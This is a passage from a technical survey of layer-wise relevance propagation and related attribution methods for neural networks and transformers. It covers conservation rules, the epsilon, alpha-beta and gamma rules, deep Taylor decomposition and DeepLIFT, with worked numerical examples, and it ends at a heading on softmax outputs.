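# Layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers: conservation rules for GELU, softmax and layer normalization

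## Attribution scores and the non-linear parts of a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, explains one output of a neural network. It takes the number to be explained, such as the score a language model gives to a candidate next word, and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every part of the input holds a share of it. The shares must add up to the same total at every layer, a condition called conservation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations for which the original rules do not meet this condition, so researchers have proposed a series of replacement rules. A simpler method, gradient-times-input, needs no special rules. The main dispute is whether conserving the total gives explanations that fit the model's behaviour better than gradient-times-input does.

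### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each input token first becomes an embedding, a long vector of numbers from a learned table. From there on it helps to think, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, of a residual stream: one running vector per position in the text, which starts as the embedding and to which every later component adds its output. In the layout that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives for current models, each layer makes two additions:

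$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{\text{mid}}))$$

Attn is the attention block, which moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately, and Norm rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final function then turns the logits into probabilities. LRP studies usually explain a logit.

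The residual stream is a sum, so the logit is roughly a sum too, with one term for each attention head, each MLP and the original embedding. These terms show which components contributed directly to the answer, but not which input tokens led to a component's output, because the components are not linear.

**Attention** starts with three learned matrices, which turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a matching score. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. In the notation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

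$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(s)_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The layer runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Each head is non-linear in three places: the product of queries and keys, the softmax, and the product of attention weights and values. The two products are non-linear because both factors depend on the input. If the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear.

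**The MLP** multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries after the non-linear function are the network's neurons. The function in many models is the GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(x)=\Phi(x)+x\,\varphi(x)$$

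$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\varphi$ is its density. Like the older ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, GELU outputs almost $x$ for large positive $x$ and almost zero for large negative $x$. It is smooth in between, with a minimum of about −0.17 near $x=-0.75$.

Many recent models use a gated unit in the MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its activation with the entry-by-entry product ($\otimes$) of two linear maps, one of which passes through a non-linear function. His SwiGLU version is

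$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x)=\big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and GEGLU puts a GELU where SwiGLU has the Swish. At equal parameter count both predicted held-out text better than the plain ReLU or GELU versions. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), so an attribution method for current models has to cope with a product of activations inside the MLP as well as inside attention.

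**Normalization** comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, drops the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, for comparable performance at less running time:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j=\frac{x_j-\mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}}\,\gamma_j+\beta_j, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j=\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_k x_k^2+\varepsilon}}\,\gamma_j$$

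Here $N$ is the number of entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only the division is non-linear. If every entry of $x$ doubles, the output barely changes.

### Gradient-times-input

An attribution gives each input, here each token, a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output. The obvious raw material is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input value. A derivative measures sensitivity: how fast the output would change if that input moved a little. To get from sensitivity to contribution, gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the value the input actually has:

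$$R(x_i)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A token's embedding has many entries, so the token's score is the sum of these products over all of them.

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1-2x_2$ has an output of 4 at $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$. Multiplying each derivative (3 and −2) by its input gives scores of 6 and −2, which sum to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a linear function, any attribution satisfying three standard requirements coincides with this gradient-times-input method. Adding a constant breaks the sum. With $f=3x_1-2x_2+5$, the output is 9 but the scores still sum to 4. The missing 5 belongs to the constant, or bias, and not to any input, an effect called bias absorption.

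Non-linear functions cause worse problems. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the function has saturated, so its derivative is zero and gradient-times-input gives a score of $2\times 0=0$, although only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

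Something similar happens in an attention head. Suppose two positions have matching scores of 6 and 0. The softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9975. Its derivative with respect to the score of 6 is $0.9975\times 0.0025$, or about 0.0025, so gradient-times-input gives that score an attribution of about 0.015. Yet setting the score to 0 would cut the weight to 0.5. The gradient is small because the weight is already close to 1, so gradient-times-input misses most of the score's effect.

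With products, the scores add up to too much instead of too little. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$, the output is 6 and the derivatives are 3 and 2. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives both a score of 6, so the total is 12, twice the output.

### Conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, state the property that these examples violate: the scores of the inputs must sum to the output of the network, so that each input contributes a share of it. They call it conservation. Other authors call it completeness or efficiency. LRP imposes it on every layer as well as on the network as a whole. Writing $R_i^{l}$ for the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, meaning the score that LRP passes backwards,

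$$\sum_i R_i^{l-1}=\sum_j R_j^{l}$$

and the relevance at the top equals the logit under explanation.

One reason to want conservation is that it gives the scores a unit. If a logit of 8 splits into 5, 2 and 1, the first token accounts for five eighths of it. If the scores sum to 0.3 or 40 instead, only their order is meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where people use the number itself and not just the top label, so they want the scores to account for all of it.

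A less obvious reason conservation matters is that losing relevance can change the ranking of tokens. In a transformer, relevance flowing back through the residual stream divides at every block, with some following the direct path around the block and some going through it. If an operation inside the block loses most of the relevance that enters it, tokens that influenced the output through that block fall in the ranking, and tokens that acted along the direct path rise. Ali and colleagues warn of this, noting that broken conservation can leave some attention heads over- or underrepresented. A uniform loss would not change the ranking, since it would multiply every score by the same factor.

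Conservation also makes errors easy to find. Ali and colleagues rewrite gradient-times-input as a layer-by-layer rule and compare the total relevance entering each component with the total leaving it. This identifies the operations that break conservation, which is more specific than saying that gradients are noisy.

Conservation is still a weak constraint. A method that assigns the entire logit to the first token, whatever the text, conserves but explains nothing. Sensible methods that conserve can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, with a starting point of zero. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the starting point to the input, and gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1. A method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input one half. Both attributions sum to the output, and Sundararajan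 and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), who work on LRP themselves, accept in *AttnLRP* that many decompositions conserve, and add that a faithful one must also approximate the original function closely.

The gradient depends only on the function a network computes, whereas LRP substitutes its own factors for the derivatives at each layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can therefore assign different scores in two networks that give identical outputs for every input, just because their computations are written differently. So conservation needs some evidence to support it, beyond being a tidy property.

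### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions match what the model's output depends on. Most tests of it are perturbation tests, which change the input according to the scores, rerun the model and measure the change in its output.

In the standard version, deletion, the experimenter replaces tokens one at a time with a neutral value and records the output after each replacement. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are replaced first and stay high for a long time when the least relevant are replaced first. Achtibat and colleagues measure the area between the two curves, a refinement they credit to earlier work by Brocki and Chung and by Blücher and colleagues.

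A four-token text might have a logit of 8. Deleting its most relevant tokens first might give logits of 8, 3, 1, 1 and 0, while deleting the least relevant first might give 8, 8, 7, 5 and 0. The gaps are 0, 5, 6, 4 and 0, so the area between the curves, averaged over the four deletions, is 3.75. Random scores give an area of about zero on average, and a reversed ranking gives a negative area.

Ali and colleagues restore tokens instead of deleting them. They begin with a sentence in which a placeholder for unknown words fills every position, then restore the original tokens from highest to lowest relevance while tracking the probability of the correct class. A larger area under this curve is better. With the same placeholder and output, this is the least-relevant-first deletion curve read from right to left, because restoring the top three tokens produces the same sentence as deleting all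 but the top three. Their other test, pruning, removes tokens in order of smallest *absolute* score and measures the squared change in the logits, where lower is better. A token with a large negative score therefore counts as important in pruning but comes last in the restoring test.

These perturbation tests use only the order of the attribution scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the curves unchanged. They can therefore show whether conserving relevance inside the network leads to a better ranking at the input, but not whether relevance is conserved.

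Leave-one-out does without an attribution method altogether. It removes a single token, records the change in the output, puts the token back and moves on to the next:

$$\Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }i})$$

Removing tokens one at a time takes one run of the model per token. Researchers use the result both as an attribution and as a benchmark for attributions that take less compute. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual interpretation, that a token whose removal changes nothing had no influence. This interpretation fails when evidence repeats. If a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, removing one of them changes little. Both words therefore score near zero, and the scores don't show what led to the verdict.

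The main weakness of deletion is that it feeds the model text unlike anything in its training data, such as a review with half its words replaced by placeholders. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for images, where the score may drop simply because the network has never seen such an input, regardless of which pixels the experimenter removed. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments, and also that results depend on the replacement value. Using the area between two curves helps somewhat, because both curves have the same number of tokens deleted at each step and the general damage partly cancels. Damage that depends on which tokens were deleted remains. Leave-one-out should suffer less because only one token is missing, though deleting a "not" can still leave a sentence nobody would write.

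Comparing attribution scores with annotated evidence avoids testing the model on broken inputs. Achtibat and colleagues use SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset that marks the words containing the correct answer, and keep only the questions that the model gets right. They measure how often the highest-scoring token lies inside the marked words. They also divide the number of tokens that are both positively scored and marked by the number that are at least one of the two.

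They call this plausibility, to distinguish it from faithfulness, and admit that it assumes the model relies only on the marked words, which it may not. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also affects the classification. An attribution confined to the insect would look better but be wrong. They found no empirical test that could separate a faulty attribution from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead.

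## 2015 to 2020: the first conservation rules, for networks without attention

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to determine how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's score. In their formulation, each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the neurons above it, and it passes all of that relevance to its inputs.

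These constraints do not specify how to compute the scores, and Bach and colleagues point out that scores can add up to the right total but have the wrong signs. In the earlier example $3x_1-2x_2$, with terms of 6 and −2, sharing the output of 4 in proportion to the absolute size of the terms gives 3 and 1, so $x_2$ gets a positive score even though its term lowered the output. They therefore prefer rules in which each input's share reflects the sign and size of its own term.

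### The epsilon rule, worked by hand

Most layers in the networks of that period compute a weighted sum and apply a non-linear function $g$ to it:

$$z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij},\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j,\qquad x_j=g(z_j)$$

The epsilon rule shares the relevance of neuron $j$ in proportion to the terms of its sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

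The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. The activation function $g$ does not appear in the rule. Bach and colleagues note that once $R_j$ is fixed, $g$ does not affect how $R_j$ divides among the inputs, so relevance passes through $g$ unchanged. They defend this for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, which both increase monotonically and pass through the origin.

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

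$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2+1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+4x_2),\qquad y=2h_1+h_2$$

At $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ the hidden values are 4 and 2, and the output is $8+2=10$. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the output's relevance of 10 divides into 8 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$. The sum inside $h_1$ has the terms 4, −1 and a bias of 1, which total 4. The relevance of $h_1$ therefore divides into $8\times\frac44=8$ for $x_1$, $8\times\frac{-1}{4}=-2$ for $x_2$ and $8\times\frac14=2$ for the bias. Inside $h_2$ the terms are −2 and 4, so $x_1$ receives −2 and $x_2$ receives 4. The inputs end with $8-2=6$ and $-2+4=2$, a total of 8. The other 2, a fifth of the output, is assigned to the bias.

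A bias absorbs $b_j/z_j$ of a neuron's relevance, a fraction that can exceed one. If the input terms sum to −3 and the bias is 5, the neuron's value is 2, so the bias absorbs 2.5 times the neuron's relevance and the inputs receive −1.5 times it. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs when this loss matters. This restores the total but also gives relevance to inputs that are zero.

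The constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs relevance too. With $\varepsilon=1$ in both layers, the inputs of the example receive 4.61 and 0.97, the bias receives 1.45, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs the remaining 2.97. The loss is largest where $z_j$ is small, so $x_1$ now receives almost five times as much relevance as $x_2$, instead of three times as much. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses $\varepsilon=1$ in the final layer for its LRP heatmaps of tissue images.

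### Rules that favour positive terms

The epsilon rule gives extreme scores when large terms cancel. If a neuron adds 10 and −9, one unit of relevance turns into +10 and −9. A larger $\varepsilon$ damps these values by discarding relevance. Bach and colleagues proposed the alpha-beta rule as a way to stabilize the scores without that loss. It normalizes the positive and the negative terms separately:

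$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Here $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive terms and $z_j^-$ is the sum of the negative terms, each including the bias if it has the matching sign. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and $\alpha+\beta=1$, which reverses the sign of $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, negative terms receive no relevance, so in the neuron above the +10 input receives one unit and the −9 input receives zero.

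The gamma rule is a later, softer variant for layers whose inputs are not negative. It inflates the positive weights by a factor $1+\gamma$ before applying the proportional split:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

The sum in the denominator includes the bias as an extra input with value 1. At $\gamma=0$ this is the epsilon rule without the stabilizer, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\beta=0$. In practice, researchers use different rules in different layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) lowers $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers of an image classifier and uses the plain proportional rule in its dense layers.

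Applied to the hidden neurons of the small network, with the output still split into 8 and 2, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon$ close to 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 6.44 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 6.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 10.8 | −4 | 3.2 |

Every row sums to 10, yet the last one gives $x_2$ the opposite sign. Setting $x_2$ to zero and rerunning the network does not settle the matter, because the output stays at 10: what $h_1$ gains, $h_2$ loses. (The output neuron keeps the plain rule in all four rows because it has no negative terms. With $\alpha=2$ its relevance would double.)

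### Deep Taylor decomposition

The first rules came with little reason to choose one over another. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, call the choice up to then mainly heuristic, and derive rules from the Taylor expansion of a function around a reference point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i)+r$$

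The remainder $r$ contains the higher-order terms. If the reference $\tilde x$ is a root, meaning $f(\tilde x)=0$, and the remainder is small, the first-order terms add up to approximately the output, and each one is the relevance of its input.

Finding a good root for a whole network is slow, and the remainder can be large. Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so the remainder vanishes and the choice of root determines the rule. For example, $\max(0,2x_1-x_2)$ equals 3 at $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$. With the root at the origin, the scores are 4 and −1, as under the proportional rule. The nearest root, $(0.8, 1.6)$, gives 2.4 and 0.6, in proportion to the squared weights. If only inputs with positive weights may change, the root is $(0.5, 1)$ and the scores are 3 and 0. This reproduces the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$,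 $\beta=0$, which Montavon and colleagues call the $z^+$ rule.

The derivation turns an arbitrary choice of rule into a choice of reference point, which is easier to discuss but not obviously less arbitrary. Montavon and colleagues restrict this point, the root, to values that the layer below could produce, which rules out negative activations after a ReLU. They also require biases to be zero or negative, since a positive bias can keep a neuron active at the origin. In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as on its inputs, so they approximate it with a "relevance model" built like a single ReLU layer.

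One test of conservation used a one-hidden-layer network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of the output. The layer-wise rules kept all of it, as the theory predicts for this network, whose biases stayed at or below zero throughout training.

The expansion also shows what becomes of a layer with no convenient root. Multiplying out the bracket separates the part that belongs to the inputs from everything else:

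$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x}+\tilde b,\qquad \tilde b=f(\tilde x)-\sum_i \tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x}+r$$

Each first-order term is attributed to its input, and $\tilde b$ acts like a bias that belongs to no input. If the reference is the actual input, $\tilde x=x$, the first-order part is gradient-times-input, which conserves relevance exactly when $\tilde b$ is zero.

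### When gradient-times-input already conserves

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if scaling all its inputs by a positive factor $\lambda$ scales its output by $\lambda^k$. Differentiating $f(\lambda x)=\lambda^k f(x)$ with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda=1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x)$$

The leftover term is therefore $\tilde b=(1-k)f(x)$, so gradient-times-input conserves relevance only when the degree $k$ is one. The product $x_1x_2$ has degree two, which is why its gradient-times-input scores summed to 12 when the output was 6. Normalization layers have a degree close to zero, because their output barely changes when the input doubles, and almost all the relevance is lost.

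A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree one. Doubling the input of a linear layer doubles its output, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so doubling the network's input doubles its output at any depth. A network with biases is homogeneous only in its inputs and biases together, so the biases receive whatever relevance the inputs do not. In the worked example, the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs are 3 and 2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and 2, the same scores as the epsilon rule. The derivative with respect to the bias is 2, which equals the share the bias absorbed.

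Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove this match in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* by working backwards from the output. Suppose the relevance of a hidden neuron $j$ equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it, as it does for the output neuron. The proportional rule divides this relevance by $z_j$ and multiplies it by $x_iw_{ij}$. For an active ReLU, the activation equals $z_j$, so they cancel and leave $x_iw_{ij}$ times the derivative. By the chain rule, summing over $j$ gives $x_i$ times the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$. The same step works at every layer, including with max-pooling.

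Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to other activation functions. The epsilon rule is always equivalent to gradient-times-input with the derivative $g'(z)$ at each non-linearity replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For ReLU the two are equal. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z=3$ the derivative is about 0.01 and the ratio is 0.33, so the epsilon rule still passes a good deal of relevance through a saturated neuron. On a network with no biases, the epsilon rule is also equivalent to DeepLIFT, a method that measures differences from a reference input, when the reference is zero.

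The substitution can produce very large ratios. For example, a sigmoid outputs about 0.5 at $z=0.01$, so the ratio of output to input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions and concentrated the scores on a few features. They suspect the cause is these large ratios, which only $\varepsilon$ limits. Relevance still passes through each activation unchanged in these networks, so conserving it there was not enough to make the attributions meaningful.

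GELU lacks the homogeneity that makes ReLU networks easy to handle. It passes through the origin, so the ratio of its output to its input stays bounded, but doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from $\mathrm{GELU}(1)=0.841$ to $\mathrm{GELU}(2)=1.954$. Gradient-times-input for a single GELU at $z=1$ gives 1.083, which is 29% more than the output. Near GELU's minimum the derivative is close to zero, so the score nearly vanishes although the output does not. The discrepancy fades far from zero, so how much relevance a real network gains or loses this way depends on the inputs its neurons receive.

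### Objections to the early rules

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can score two networks differently even though they compute the same function. This is true of some rules but not others. For example, $y=3x_1+x_2$ can also be computed as $y=u-v$, with $u=3x_1+2x_2$ and $v=x_2$. At $x_1=x_2=1$ both versions give 4. The $z^+$ rule assigns 3 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ in the direct version, but in the longer version it assigns all 4 units to $u$ and none to $v$, then splits them into 2.4 for $x_1$ and 1.6 for $x_2$. The proportional rule assigns 3 and 1 in both versions. On ReLU networks it equals gradient-times-input, which depends only on the function, so the objection does not apply there as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. It does apply to the alpha-beta and gamma rules, and to the epsilon rule with other activations or a large $\varepsilon$.

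Whether this is a defect depends on what an explanation should describe. Montavon and colleagues distinguish methods that treat the network as a function and ignore its layers from methods that pass relevance along its connections. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may accept different explanations for networks that compute the same function in different ways. But an attribution should not change just because a programmer split one linear layer into two.

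Kindermans and colleagues raised a different problem, noise in the data. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* notes that the proportional rule treats every input direction as informative. A toy model in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) illustrates the problem. Its first input is a signal plus a disturbance, and its second is the disturbance alone, so a linear model must subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the scores are 4 and −3. The scores sum to the output, but most of the first and all of the second come from the disturbance. They are therefore a poor account of where the signal lies in the data, though they correctly describe what the model computes, which is what faithfulness concerns.

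The most damaging criticism concerns rules that keep only positive terms. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, observe that the $z^+$ rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices converges, under mild conditions, to a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The following matrix is a small illustration:

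$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the first of two neurons, its distribution is (0.7, 0.3) after one layer and (0.61, 0.39) after two. If it all starts on the second, the distributions are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.52, 0.48). Each layer shrinks the gap between the two results to 30% of its size, so after five layers they differ by about 0.002. Every step conserves relevance exactly because the columns of $A$ sum to one, but the repeated steps erase the information about where the relevance started, and therefore about which output the method was explaining.

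Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the top with random vectors and measured how closely the backward pass aligned them. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a small one and the standard image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Most of the rules they tested reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The proportional rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. For the rules that did, explaining a randomly chosen class gave almost the same picture as explaining the correct one. A common recipe, which uses the proportional rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones, helped only partly. On VGG-16 the upper layers could rescale regions of the picture but not highlight different details, and on ResNet-50 the convergence remained. They conclude that negative relevance is essential.

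They also used a check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018, which randomizes the network's weights from the last layer downwards to see whether the explanation changes. Explanations from the converging rules hardly changed. Binder and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, disputed this evidence. The check scores explanations by how similar the pictures are before and after randomization. They proved that pictures of uncorrelated noise score close to the best possible value, so noisy gradient methods pass easily. They also showed why a faithful explanation may stay partly the same. If the intact lower layers ignore a patch of lake or grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it, whether they are random or trained. In networks with skip connections, randomizing one layer may barely alter the output. On ResNet-34, the class scores before and after correlated strongly.

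This reply weakens the case for ranking methods by randomization. It does not affect the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the matrix product converges, because they showed this without comparing pictures or changing any weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as the typical problem of methods that modify the backward pass.

Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and compared the effect on the classifier with the scores. Several LRP variants did substantially better than gradient-times-input. So did guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values at each ReLU and is not designed to conserve anything. On ReLU networks like those in their other experiments, gradient-times-input already conserves everything except the biases' share. The advantage in this test therefore probably came from less noise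 and the handling of cancelling terms, not from conservation.

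## 2017 onwards: DeepLIFT and attribution by difference from a reference input

The epsilon rule's very large ratios come from dividing a neuron's output by its input. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, instead divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input. It measures these changes by running the network on the actual input and on a neutral reference input, then comparing the two values of every neuron. When a sigmoid's input rises from 0 to 0.01, its output rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, so the ratio of changes is 0.25, almost exactly the derivative, compared with about 50 under the epsilon rule.

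### Scoring a difference

Write $\Delta t=t-t^0$ for the difference between a neuron's actual value and its value on the reference input. DeepLIFT gives each input $x_i$ a contribution $C_{x_i\to t}$ such that

$$\sum_i C_{x_i\to t}=\Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is a form of conservation in which the contributions sum to the difference between the logit and its value on the reference input, rather than to the logit itself as in LRP.

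The backward pass carries multipliers, which are contributions per unit of change, and combines them with a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives:

$$m_{x\to t}=\frac{C_{x\to t}}{\Delta x},\qquad m_{x_i\to z}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to z}$$

For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. The bias receives nothing, because a constant has the same value in both runs. For a function with a single input, the change in output has only one possible source, so summation-to-delta fixes the multiplier:

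$$m_{x\to y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

The Rescale rule uses the ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input $x$, both measured from a reference. When $x$ is very close to its reference, Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative, which the ratio approaches, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. The rule needs only the function's values at two points, so it applies to a GELU as readily as to a ReLU.

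The rule handles saturation. The network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and still outputs 1 if either drops to 0, so leave-one-out gives both inputs a score of zero. Gradient-times-input does the same because the derivatives are zero. From a reference of (0, 0), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each input gets a score of 0.5. The film review with two interchangeable negative words has the same structure.

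Thresholds cause the opposite problem. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, gradient-times-input gives $x$ a score of 0 at 9.9. At 10.1 it gives $x$ a score of 10.1 and the bias −10, although the output is only 0.1. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives $x$ a score of 0.1 at 10.1.

### Cancelling terms and the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule still gives odd results when positive and negative terms cancel inside a neuron. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ can be computed as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, the ReLU's input is −2, so it outputs 0. It also outputs 0 at the reference (0, 0), so its multiplier is 0. The rule therefore attributes all of the output to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, even though the output depends on both.

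The RevealCancel rule treats the positive part $\Delta x^+$ and the negative part $\Delta x^-$ of a neuron's input separately. The positive part gets its average effect on the output, once with the negative part absent and once with it present:

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big]$$

Swapping the positive and negative parts in the formula gives $\Delta y^-$. In the example, the positive part is 1 and the negative part is −3. Adding the positive part alone raises the ReLU from 0 to 1, and adding it after the negative part changes nothing, so the average is $\Delta y^+=0.5$. The same steps give $\Delta y^-=-0.5$. Subtracting the ReLU from $x_1$ then gives each input a contribution of 0.5.

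This average is a Shapley value, which in game theory is the average difference a player makes over all orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the two parts of the neuron's input, and a part joins by changing from its reference value to its actual value.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on two kinds of convolutional network, the first of which classified handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to erase, aiming to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Across 1,000 images, RevealCancel shifted the output towards the target digit more than the other backward-pass methods. Replacing it with the Rescale rule on some layers made the results worse, although both rules conserve the same total. Integrated gradients also conserves the change in output, but it did no better than gradient-times-input.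 The gain on this task therefore came from how RevealCancel split cancelling terms, not from conservation.

The second network, which like the first had no attention layers, searched simulated 200-letter DNA sequences for the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. For the output that required both patterns, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer removed these misses. In the convolutional layers, the Rescale rule was less noisy than RevealCancel, probably because RevealCancel can pass scores through an inactive neuron that is only picking up noise.

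### A softmax at the output

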